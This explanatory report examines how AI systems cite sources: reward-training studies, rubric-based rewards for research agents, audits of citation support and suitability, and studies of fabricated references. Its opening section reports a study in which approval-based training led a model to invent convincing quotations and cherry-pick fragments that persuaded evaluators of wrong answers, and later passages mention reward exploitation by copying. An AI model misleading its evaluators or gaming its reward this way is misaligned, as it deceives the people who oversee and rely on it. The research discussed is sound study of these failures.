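| Reading questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in any version, and careless evaluators don't seem to explain the results. Those who judged the reading questions earned twice as much for a correct judgment as for a wrong one, and they used their full three minutes both before and after the model's training.

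The model made up evidence even before this training, but evaluators sometimes found it nonsensical or irrelevant. After the training, the made-up evidence was more convincing. When the model argued for a wrong answer about open-access journals, it produced passages formatted as quotations and full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. GopherCite's constrained sampling would have blocked invented quotations like these, but not the real fragments that the model selected to defend other wrong answers. Even evaluators who checked those fragments against the passage found them hard to deal with.

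A later re-examination casts serious doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found from the code that the model being trained on the reading questions received only the beginning of each passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the software cut them to roughly a tenth of that. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it classified 86% to 88% of them as no longer containing enough information to identify the right answer. The reward model didn't receive the passage at all.

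Under those conditions, the model had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Training could improve almost nothing except persuasiveness. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code with the Chatbot Arena reward, the trained model chose the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of the questions.

They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model that could read it, and had that model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had stayed at about 50%. When they withheld the full passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. When they ran the original code, the reward had risen while accuracy fell. This no longer happened, even without the full passage, so the effect seems to depend on the particular model or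 prompt as well as on the missing text.

Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were deliberate, because real evaluators also work with incomplete information. This is true of many evaluators, but the original paper didn't mention the limits and presented the set-up as standard practice. Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three versions and left out the tests with human evaluators. A model can become more accurate overall and also more convincing when it is wrong, and their experiment can't rule this out. They also accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that it has led to misleading behaviour in real products trained on users' feedback.

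The Wen study is therefore best read as a warning about reward models that can't see the source. This applies to some extent to WebGPT and GopherCite. Menick and colleagues gave their reward model only the quotation, not the full page, so that it would have the same information as the raters. WebGPT's reward model also worked from the answer and its quoted references. Both models could detect that a quotation didn't match an answer, but not that the next paragraph of the page contradicted it.

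### How developers train for citations in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on citations has focused on research agents, which run many searches and write long reports. Human raters took 10 minutes to compare two short answers, so comparing such reports would be very slow, and several published training methods use an automated judge instead. In the *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), for example, a judge scores each finished report against a rubric, a list of criteria written in advance, and the scores become the reward. Companies may train their commercial assistants differently.

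*DR Tulu* uses a separate rubric for each question. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gives a report 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative if it describes something undesirable, and the total is

score = (sum of weight × mark) / (sum of the positive weights)

Suppose a rubric has two desirable criteria with a weight of 1 each and one undesirable criterion with a weight of −1. A report that fully meets all three scores (1 + 1 − 1) / 2, or 0.5.

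A stronger model, GPT-4.1, writes the initial criteria from web search results and adds more during training after comparing several reports on the same question. Criteria on which every report gets the same mark are dropped because the model can't learn anything from them. The criteria that describe undesirable traits are partly meant to stop the model from exploiting the reward, such as by copying retrieved text word for word. Copying raises citation precision, the share of citations that support the claims they are attached to. GopherCite's developers wanted quotations to be exact copies, but a report made of copied passages has little value even though its citations fully support it.

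This training raised DR Tulu's score from 72.3 to 88.3 on a test of scientific literature questions. The score combines citation quality with other qualities, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from better citations.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, state exactly how much citations count in their reward:

reward = 0.5 × content + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × searching

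The reward combines separate scores for different aspects of the report, and the citation score measures whether the cited sources support the claims. If each score runs from 0 to 1, raising the citation score from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.1 to the reward, the same as raising the content score by 0.2. Following the required format counts as much as citing well. An agent can therefore make up for weak citations with better content or formatting, whereas WebGPT's raters were supposed to treat unsupported information as the most important factor when comparing answers.

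Zhu and colleagues also take their criteria from a different source. Most systems ask a model what a good answer to a given question should contain. Zhu and colleagues start with a topic, divide it into narrower questions, and keep only those that documents in their collection can answer. A model then uses this material to write both the research question and the criteria for judging reports on it. The criteria therefore rest on evidence that the agent being trained did not choose. An agent loses marks for leaving out an inconvenient finding that is among the criteria, even if all its citations are accurate.

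This partly addresses cherry-picking, and is probably the most promising difference from the older systems. It works only if the inconvenient finding is in the collection, which consists of Wikipedia and scientific papers, and if the model writing the criteria rates it as important. People play almost no part in the process. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the roughly 9,000 training examples, GPT-5.1 checked them, and a third model judged the reports.

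*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) trains search agents with a reward that takes citations into account, then tests whether the training carries over to long research reports. In that test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores each report for comprehensiveness, insight, following instructions and readability. A higher score may well mean a more useful report, but not necessarily a better-cited one, because none of the four scores measures whether the cited pages support the text.

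## Audits of whether cited pages support the text

Audits check the citations of finished AI systems, whereas training rewards score them during development. An auditor collects answers, opens the cited pages and judges whether they support the claims. In 2023, people did this by hand for four AI search products. By 2026, auditors were using automated judges to grade hundreds of thousands of citations, and some were also grading whether the cited pages were suitable sources.

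### Citation recall and precision

Most measures of support are versions of two basic ones. Citation recall is the share of claims in an answer that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claims. This invented answer about cycling has five claims and six citations:

| Claim | What the cited pages contain | Claim fully supported? | Citations that count |
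|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling strengthens the leg muscles. | Page A confirms it. Page B is about bicycle repair. | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Cycling puts little stress on the knees. | Page C confirms it. | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol. | Page D confirms the part about the heart, and page E the part about cholesterol. | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Cycling to work cuts sick leave by half. | Page F reports a fall of 15%. | No | 0 of 1 |
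| Most adults can learn to cycle in a day. | No citation | No | None |

Three of the five claims have full support, so citation recall is 60%. Four of the six citations support their claims, so citation precision is 67%.

The treatment of partial support follows *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023). Pages D and E each confirm only half of a claim, but both count because together they confirm all of it. Page F confirms that sick leave falls, but no page confirms that it halves, so page F doesn't count.

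It is easy to do well on one measure alone. As Liu and colleagues point out, a system that cited every page on the internet after every sentence would have high recall and very low precision. A system that cited only its safest claim would have perfect precision and low recall. Auditors can combine the two in a single score called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the cycling answer, F1 is about 63%. A person checking an answer finds claims with nothing to check them against when recall is low, and wastes time on pages that don't help when precision is low.

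### AI search products in 2023

Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in February and March 2023. The questions included past Google searches, new Reddit posts, debate topics and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Thirty-four trained annotators compared the answers with the cited pages. They used a test from Rashkin and colleagues, in which a page P supports a statement s if it is accurate to say "According to P, s." They spent about four minutes on each answer with citations. Three annotators judged each of 250 answers, and any two agreed more than 82% of the time.

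On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. The systems differed widely:

| System | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

YouChat left most of its sentences without support, which lowered the average recall. The other three systems averaged 65%. Recall was also higher for Google searches with a short factual answer (63.4%) than for the Oxford essay questions (44.3%). Liu and colleagues suggest that systems write unsupported sentences when a search finds no page that answers the question.

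The annotators also rated how helpful and informative each answer seemed. The system with the most precise citations got the lowest rating, and the one with the least precise got the highest. The correlation between citation precision and rating was −0.96.

That number is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from only four systems, whose average ratings differ by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. The annotators also rated usefulness before they judged the citations, so their ratings don't show whether people still consider an answer useful after finding bad citations in it.

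Copying may explain the pattern. Systems that copied more closely from their sources had higher citation precision, because a source nearly always supports a sentence copied from it. But a copied sentence may not answer the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat repeated statements about biological evolution. Both of its citations were accurate, but they didn't help answer the question. DR Tulu's developers penalized copying for a similar reason.

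### How the 2026 audits graded support

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as research agents that search the web and write reports. They drew on 130 research questions, although the success rates they report fit 30 questions per model better, so some of the differences between models may rest on few reports. Software paired each sentence with its citation and downloaded the page, and each pair then had to pass three tests:

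1. The link opens a readable page.
2. The page is about the same topic as the sentence. An automated judge decides this from up to 5,000 characters of the page.
3. The page supports the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence, or is at least consistent with them. A sentence fails if the page contradicts it or doesn't mention the facts, or if the judge is uncertain.

One of their rules may make the third test too harsh. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the software also assigns it to all the uncited sentences before it. This often matches how models cite, but if the citation belongs only to the last sentence, the earlier ones are likely to fail. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but they don't report how often its verdicts matched people's.

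Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) did a much larger audit in *Verified Misguidance* and checked their judge more carefully. They took 400 questions from each of 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They chose subjects, such as medicine, law and personal finance, in which a good answer takes expertise and companies have an interest in what people believe. Ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity answered all 11,200 questions, and the researchers graded 761,495 of their citations.

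Each citation received three scores from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a failure. The first score measures how well the cited page supports the sentence. The second measures how suitable the type of source is for the subject, using a fixed table of ratings, so a personal blog may be acceptable for a cooking question but not for a medical one. The third, also taken from a fixed table, measures how well the page's purpose fits the question, so a promotional page cited for a factual question gets a lower score. Panels of specialists independently rated the entries in both tables, and their ratings agreed closely with the researchers' own.

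The automated judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored support and sorted questions and pages into the categories used in the tables. To test the judge, three people labelled 200 examples for each task. Cohen's kappa between the judge and their majority label was between 0.79 and 0.88, which is strong agreement. The samples are too small to show whether the judge was equally reliable for all ten models, but the test is much better evidence about a grader than Onweller and colleagues provide.

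### Five failures, from easiest to hardest to notice

Citations can fail in ways that take very different amounts of work to discover:

| Failure | What it takes to notice |
|---|---|
| Dead link | Clicking the link |
| Irrelevant page | Skimming the page |
| Distorted source | Finding the right passage and comparing it with the claim |
| Accurate citation of a bad source | Finding out who published the page, or what better sources report |
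| Unfaithful citation | Running the model again with different documents |

Current systems do well on the failures that are easiest to notice and much worse on those that take more work.

At least 94% of links worked for each of the 11 commercial models that Onweller and colleagues tested. Seo and colleagues found that between 2.1% and 15.5% of each model's citations led to pages that no longer existed or could not be reached. The rate was above 14% for both Google models. Models made up some of the dead links, but others once worked. One model cited the Fifth National Climate Assessment, an authoritative US government report, at an address that the government had shut down months earlier.

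*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review, describes a test that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism ran in February 2025. The researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Most tools guessed when they couldn't find an article, instead of declining to answer. ChatGPT identified 134 articles wrongly but expressed doubt only 15 times. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages. The test was harder for tools that publishers had blocked from their sites, but a Google search for each excerpt returned the original article among the first three results.

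For the commercial models in the Onweller audit, between 81% and 96% of citations led to a page on the right topic. In the Tow Center's test, DeepSeek credited the wrong publication for 115 of its 200 excerpts. Other tools sometimes linked to a republished copy on Yahoo News or AOL instead of the original. A reader could still confirm the words from such a copy, but the original publisher would lose the credit and the visit.

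Far fewer citations pass when the judge compares the claim with the page than when it checks only that the link works or the page is relevant. In the Onweller audit, the share of citations that passed the fact check ranged from 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) among commercial models, and fell to 24% for one open model. The gap is clearest for GPT-5.4. Only one of its links failed in more than 2,000 checks, and 94% of its citations led to a relevant page, but only 48% passed the fact check. A reader who clicked a few of its links and glanced at the pages would probably trust the citations.

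Seo and colleagues found that 30.6% of citations pointed to pages that did not support the claim, ranging from 12.3% for Claude Haiku to 44.9% for the worst model. In most of these cases the claim was not on the page at all, although Seo and colleagues describe the citations as distorting their sources. Subtle distortions, such as leaving out an important qualification, were less common.

Liu and colleagues reproduce an AI answer with the claim that the James Webb Space Telescope took the first direct image of an exoplanet, a planet that orbits another star. The answer cites a NASA page, but that page is about the first time researchers used Webb to confirm an exoplanet. Because the claim and the page both describe a first involving Webb and an exoplanet, someone who had to ask what Webb has discovered would be unlikely to notice the mismatch without reading closely.

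Experts can notice when an answer uses a source selectively, which an automated fact check can miss. In *Search Engines in the AI Era*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025) watched 21 people with specialist knowledge use YouChat, Bing Copilot or Perplexity. The participants asked technical questions from their own fields and questions about public debates, such as whether zoos should exist. All 21 came across citations that didn't support the text, and 18 found important claims with no citation. Nineteen noticed that the system had presented only one side of a source. One described a page that listed arguments for and against, while the answer used only those that fitted the question.

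These figures count people who noticed a problem at least once in a 90-minute session, so they don't show what share of citations were bad. They suggest that checking took real effort, and 14 of the 21 people said the systems made extra work because they had to verify the answers.

The SourceCheckup project tested whether the pages that models cited supported the models' medical statements. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, reports that answers could have valid links without being fully supported, even when the models retrieved documents. Seo and colleagues, summarizing earlier research, report that up to 90% of medical answers lacked full support from their sources.

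A page can fully support a claim and still be a poor reason to believe it. Seo and colleagues judged 27.1% of citations unsuitable for their subject. For most models, the rate nearly doubled on subjects where bad advice does the most harm, such as health and finance. Blogs and social media supplied 29.2% of all citations and companies another 21.1%, compared with 17.5% for official institutions and 8.8% for research. Almost a fifth of the citations failed only on suitability, so someone who checked only whether the page supported the claim would have accepted them.

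On one medical question, about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion but cited different sources. Anthropic's cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs, most of which didn't support what the models wrote.

The suitability score is based on the type of source and not on what the page says, so a careful doctor's blog fails on a medical question and an outdated official page passes. The 27.1% figure therefore measures risk rather than the share of pages that turned out to be wrong.

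Models that did well on support often did worse on suitability. Claude Haiku failed on support for 12.3% of its citations and cited unsuitable sources 30.1% of the time, while GPT-5's rates were 42.3% and 8.0%. Two models from the same company usually had similar results, even when one was much larger. Seo and colleagues think this is because they share a search engine, which determines the pages they can choose from. If so, a better language model won't fix the choice of sources unless the search improves too.

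In September 2026, NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings for news sources, published an audit in *Politico* of how chatbots cite election news. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), seven chatbots answered prompts involving 12 partisan sites that look like local newspapers. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, the only source named in the text was a partisan site.

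The rates ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. If each chatbot gave the same number of answers, these rates represent only 7 and 17 answers out of 24, so the ranking could easily change in a second test. The prompts also involved subjects connected with these sites, so the overall rate is not an estimate for ordinary election questions. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. These limitations do not account for the missing labels. A reader who opened The Alaska Navigator would find what looked like a local paper, and would need outside reporting to learn that One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, was behind it.

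Other evidence suggests that which sources an answer uses depends on how the company filters its search results. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported that ChatGPT's answers picked up sites of unknown origin that targeted important US House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them. Ordinary search engines have the same weakness. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that AI answers and search engine links led to state-controlled and state-aligned media at largely similar rates. The chatbots also failed less often than the search results, which counted as failing when the relevant links on the first page offered only false information.

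Repeated sources can also mislead readers. In a study by Venkit and colleagues, twelve participants found separate citations that led to the same or nearly identical content. Even if each citation is accurate, a reader who treats three such citations as independent confirmations would be too confident.

A citation is unfaithful if the model didn't get the claim from the cited page, even if the page works, is relevant and reputable, and fully supports the claim. Comparing the answer with the page can't reveal this, so neither of the 2026 audits measures it. Seo and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean support, so a citation that the model added after writing the claim could get full marks.

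The direct evidence of unfaithful citations comes from experiments like that of Wallat and colleagues, in which planting words in another document was enough, in many cases, to make the model cite that document. They could run this test because they controlled which documents the model received. Outside auditors of a commercial chatbot usually see only the answer and its links, and don't control what the search returns. So there is much less evidence about how common unfaithful citations are in the products people use than about any of the other failures.

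When a cited page doesn't support a claim, that can be a sign that the model got the claim elsewhere. One expert in the study by Venkit and colleagues found a true statement that didn't seem to be in the cited source, and couldn't tell where the system had got it. The model may have learned it in training or read it on another page. But a model can also misread the page it cites, so the rate of unsupported citations doesn't show how many are unfaithful, meaning that the model didn't use the cited page. When the page does support the claim, the model may still have got it elsewhere, but there is no mismatch to suggest this.

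### Does more searching or citing make support worse?

Onweller and colleagues argue that models that cite more are less accurate. OpenAI's models produced the most citations and passed the fact check 39% to 59% of the time, compared with 52% to 77% for Anthropic's. These ranges overlap, and the companies' models differ in many other ways. Seo and colleagues, however, found that citations failed to support the text less often in answers with more of them. The failure rate was 33.7% in answers with one to five citations and 28.2% in those with more than 20. Over the same range, the rate of unsuitable sources rose from 22.4% to 31.7%. The number of citations is therefore a poor guide to whether the pages support the text.

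The evidence that more searching does harm is stronger, because Onweller and colleagues changed the amount of searching while keeping the model the same. They set a limit on how many times the model could use its tools:

| Maximum tool uses | GPT-5.4, passed fact check | Claude Opus 4.6, passed fact check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

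Links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues think the models lose track of which fact came from which page as they gather more material. Longer searches may also lead to more detailed claims, which have more ways to fail, or the rule for assigning citations to earlier sentences may do more damage in longer reports. Whatever the cause, a report based on many searches may look thorough but be harder to trust, and it gives the reader more to check.

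### Why the headline rates are hard to compare

The failure rate an auditor reports for the invented answer about cycling depends on what they count. It is 40% for claims left unsupported, 33% for citations that fail, and 100% for answers with at least one flaw.

In the audit by Seo and colleagues, only 13.1% of Claude Sonnet's citations failed on support, but it averaged 12.7 citations per answer, and 62.9% of its answers contained at least one such failure. If failures were independent and every answer had the average number of citations, that share would be about 83% (1 − 0.869^12.7). The real figure is lower, probably because failures cluster in some answers. The share of answers with at least one citation that failed on any of the audit's three scores ranged from 71% to 96%.

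Some headline figures also combine different kinds of failure. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* gives a 90% chance that a chatbot's answer about the US midterms is flawed, counting factual errors, partisan lean and citations of foreign state-controlled outlets. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports from the same study that nearly 36% of election answers contained a factual error. Most of the flawed answers must therefore have had no factual error, but the combined figure doesn't show how many had bad citations.

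| Audit | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | A sentence without full support from its citations | 48.5% of sentences |
| Liu and colleagues | A citation that doesn't support its sentence | 25.5% of citations |
| Onweller and colleagues | A cited page that doesn't back the facts in the sentence | 23% to 61%, by commercial model |
| Seo and colleagues | A support score of 1 or 2 out of 5 | 30.6% of citations |
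| Columbia Journalism Review | A wrong answer about where a news excerpt came from | Over 60% of answers |
| NewsGuard, as described by Novaknown | At least one citation of a partisan site posing as local news | 48.2% of answers |
| Forum AI | A factual error, partisan lean or state-controlled source | 90% of election answers |

Auditors also disagree about which claims need a citation. Liu and colleagues expected one for every statement about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic", but DR Tulu's judge gives full marks to an uncited claim that needs no source. The two 2026 audits grade sentences paired with citations, so their results are closer to precision than to recall. Neither updates the 51.5% recall figure from 2023, and a system could raise its score in either by leaving its weakest claims uncited.

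Auditors also can't open some cited pages. Seo and colleagues could download only 58% of the web addresses in their sample, and forums often blocked the downloads. They argue that their failure rates are therefore too low, since forums are among the sources most likely to be problematic. This is reasonable when the question is whether a source is suitable, but less clearly so when it is whether the source supports the text, because a model can summarize a forum post accurately.

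The choice of questions also affects an audit's results. Seo and colleagues selected subjects where bad citations would be harmful, and some of NewsGuard's audits include leading questions and prompts written as if by someone trying to spread falsehoods. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends this as a way to test models where the stakes are highest. It also warns that repeating an audit weeks later will probably give different results, because chatbots and the available news both change.

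The citation failure rates of 25.5% in 2023 and 30.6% in 2026 are not directly comparable, so they don't show that citations have got worse. The later systems answered different questions, an automated judge replaced human annotators, and the threshold for failure changed. The models in both 2026 audits also now have successors. To measure progress, auditors would need to put the same questions to old and new systems and grade all the answers the same way.

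## Answers without sources, and references written from memory

The 2026 audits graded only sentences with citations. A checker can still test a claim without one, but has to search for evidence and decide when to stop, instead of just reading a cited page.

Checking an answer without sources is harder, but it has one advantage: the AI system didn't choose the evidence. When GopherCite answered that Red Bull gives people "wings", it quoted the drink's slogan as support. Someone who looked up the drink's effects themselves would probably accept that answer less readily than someone who read the quote. But a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because the claim may be false, it may be true but obscure, or the checker may have searched badly.

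### Checking a paragraph claim by claim

Suppose an AI system writes this about Claude Shannon and gives no sources: "Shannon published 'A Mathematical Theory of Communication' in 1948, while working at Bell Labs. He later won the Nobel Prize in Physics. He was the most playful scientist of his century." A careful checker would split it up like this:

| Claim | Evidence to look for | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
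| Shannon published the paper in 1948. | The paper itself | True |
| Shannon was working at Bell Labs at the time. | A biography | True |
| Shannon won the Nobel Prize in Physics. | The full list of winners, which doesn't include him | False |
| Shannon was the most playful scientist of his century. | None that could settle it | Opinion, not counted |

Two of the three checkable claims are true, so the paragraph scores 67%. The checker has to split the first sentence because it contains two facts, and either could be wrong without the other. The checker also has to replace "he" with "Shannon" so that each claim makes sense in a search. The Nobel claim takes the most thought because few pages mention a prize that someone didn't win.

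Researchers began to automate this work a few years ago. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits a text into "atomic facts" that each contain one piece of information, and calculates what share of them a reference work supports. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, checks the facts against Google search results. For each fact, a language model writes a search query and uses the results to write the next one. After five searches, it classifies the fact as supported or not supported by the results.

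SAFE checks claims using only the short extracts that Google shows under each link. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) points out that SAFE can therefore reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table or footnote further down the page, or accept a false claim because an ambiguous extract seems to confirm it.

Later tools fix some of these problems. VeriScore leaves out claims that nobody could verify and was one of the first tools to use the surrounding sentences to work out what a claim refers to, according to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026). Others are designed to save money. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes VeriFastScore, a small model trained to extract and judge all the claims in roughly a single pass, once it has the evidence. *EAVer* (2026) groups claims about the same person or thing and searches only if the model has medium or low confidence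 in at least one claim in the group, so a false claim could pass without a search if the model is highly confident in the whole group.

Models can split a text into separate claims with few errors. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses. One claim misstated the original and 13 made no sense out of context, while the model missed three other claims. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) puts the cost of splitting one paragraph-length medical conclusion into separate facts at $0.35, or $0.13 with cheaper settings, not including the cost of checking them.

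Finding and judging the evidence is harder. Fan and colleagues built a successor to SAFE that opens whole web pages and PDFs and stops searching once it has enough evidence. To test it, two postgraduates checked more than 120 claims from 10 answers to research questions. They agreed 92.5% of the time on whether the source backed the claim. The new tool matched their consensus on 87.9% of claims, and SAFE matched it on 81.8%. The gap is about seven claims, so it is only weak evidence that the new tool is better.

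An accuracy of 88% per claim also leaves a lot of room for error over a whole answer. These answers had about 12 claims each, so if the tool's mistakes were independent, it would get all 12 verdicts right only about 21% of the time (0.879^12).

The searches for all 10 answers cost about $0.11, plus the fees for the model that judged them. The people needed about 10 hours, or roughly five minutes per claim, because they had to understand the papers first. All the answers in the study had citations, so there were no uncited answers to compare them with to measure how much time the links saved.

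### How GhostCite tested 331,809 references

A model that hasn't searched for anything can still write references. It produces them as it produces other text, by predicting likely words, so a plausible author, title and journal may not belong to any real paper. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, note that models can answer a question correctly but invent the citation. A claim with a fabricated reference may therefore be true, but readers can't use the reference to check it.

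The largest test of this is by Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*. They asked 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 fields of computer science, and extracted 331,809 references from the replies. Their software then looked for each one:

1. It searched for the title in DBLP, an index of computer science papers, and in Google Scholar.
2. If that failed, it searched the web.
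3. If that failed too, a language model reread the reference in case the software had misread it, and the search began again.
4. The software compared the title with the closest match it had found. A similarity above 0.9 out of 1 counted as valid, which allows a difference of a word or two in a long title.

By this test, 50.29% of the references were invalid. The cut-off seems reasonable, since only 0.4% of references in published papers scored 0.9 or lower.

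Xu and colleagues checked by hand 400 of the references that their software had marked invalid, and confirmed 392 of them. Of the other eight, four were not papers, three were poorly indexed, and one was from outside the field. They also checked 400 of the references marked valid and found no mistakes. But the software compares only titles, so a real title with the wrong authors passes, and the true share of faulty references is probably higher than the share it found.

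The same software was much less reliable on 2.2 million references in published papers. It flagged 2,530, but people confirmed only 739 (29%) as invalid. Real references vastly outnumber bad ones in published work, so even a tiny error rate produces more false alarms than correct flags. A journal that used such a tool would still need someone to check what it flagged.

### Why the rate varies so much

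| Model | Invalid references |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.8% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.0% |
| Hunyuan A13B | 94.9% |

The average of about half therefore depends heavily on which models Xu and colleagues included. All 13 models date from 2024 or 2025, and some are small.

Across all models, the rate also varied by field, from 28.8% for computational linguistics to 80.2% for digital libraries. Even for DeepSeek, the best model overall, it ranged from 2.6% in computer vision to 52.5% in the miscellaneous category. Grok's references on artificial intelligence were all invalid, mostly because it had combined details from example papers in the prompt.

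Fame probably explains much of this. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 was more accurate about highly cited papers, and reproduced their details almost word for word once they had about 1,000 citations. A famous paper's title appears many times in a model's training data, while an obscure paper's title may appear only once. Recent papers have had less time to become famous, and the newest were published after training ended. In GhostCite, 27.6% of the references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 98.8% of those dated 2025.

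The prompt also pushed the rates up. It required an exact number of references and didn't allow an empty list, so a model that could name too few suitable papers had to break the rules or invent the rest. Xu and colleagues describe their results as a controlled baseline, not an estimate for ordinary use. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models and also found a wide range, from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. OpenAI's small model did far better in that test than its larger one in GhostCite, so a ranking from one test isn't a reliable general guide to which company's references to trust.

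In half the GhostCite runs, the researchers turned on a setting for online search and step-by-step reasoning, so not all of the references came purely from memory. The setting made no consistent difference, and GPT-5's rate rose from 42.5% to 59.0%. But the researchers used a third-party service whose setting may not have activated each company's own search tool, so the results are weak evidence on whether search helps.

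### The ChatGPT headline and the study behind it

*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025) reports a fabrication rate of 19.9%. Mallett (2025) covered the study on the technology site Tech.co in November 2025, but reported that "ChatGPT Fabricates References More Than Half the Time".

Linardon and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write six short literature reviews on mental health, then looked up all 176 references. Of these, 35 were fabricated, 64 referred to real works but had a detail wrong, such as the year or page numbers, and 77 were fully correct. The headline figure in Mallett's article combines the first two groups, which gives 99 of 176, or 56%. The breakdown appears further down in the article, but the summary box wrongly gives 141, the number of real references, as the number with errors. The study's abstract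 also overstates the total, as "nearly two-thirds".

A reader checking an answer can still find the cited paper if the reference only has a wrong page number, but not if the reference is fabricated, because the paper doesn't exist.

As in GhostCite, fabrication was more common on obscure topics. GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression, 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, which has had much less research. For a specialized review of digital treatments for binge eating, it fabricated 11 of 24 references. The samples are small, each prompt was run only once, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

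### Easy to expose, easy to believe

A fabricated paper is one of the easiest errors to prove, because a search for its title will usually reveal the problem within a minute or so.

A fabricated reference looks real to someone who doesn't search for it, because it has authors, a year and a journal in the right format. GPT-4o supplied a DOI, the permanent link that publishers assign to a paper, for 33 of its 35 fabricated references. Twelve of the links were dead, but 21 led to real papers on unrelated subjects, so a reader who only checked that one of these links opened could think the reference was real.

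Other fakes stay close to real papers. Fortune (2026) reported hundreds of AI-generated false references in at least 53 papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Some blended several real papers, while others matched a real one except for a missing co-author or an initial expanded into a guessed first name. Each submission had at least three reviewers, none of whom caught these references.

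Reviewers may not be looking for fake references. Of the 30 reviewers who answered a survey by Xu and colleagues, 77% said they didn't check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake one. Asking a chatbot to check is not a good substitute. When the researchers gave each of the 13 models 100 references, half of them invalid, the models classified only 38% correctly on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

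Among the published papers that Xu and colleagues examined, the share with at least one invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. AI may plausibly have caused the rise, but papers contained bad references before chatbots existed. A 2022 article, for example, cites a paper that can't be traced. Sixteen articles cite a real paper under the same wrong title, which may have come from a website's "cite" button.

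In October 2025, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents. The following June, GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI-generated text, published *Chasing the Hallucinations*, an investigation of the report's 45 references. According to the breakdown quoted by Going Concern, five accurately pointed to real sources, 28 had paraphrased titles or made-up details attached to a real source, and 12 were too vague or flawed to identify.

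The report's text had problems too. *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how organizations including UBS and Britain's National Health Service said the claims about their use of AI were untrue, and how KPMG withdrew the report. By then it had been public for more than seven months. Anyone could have looked up the references, and the organizations named in the report could have recognized the errors at once.

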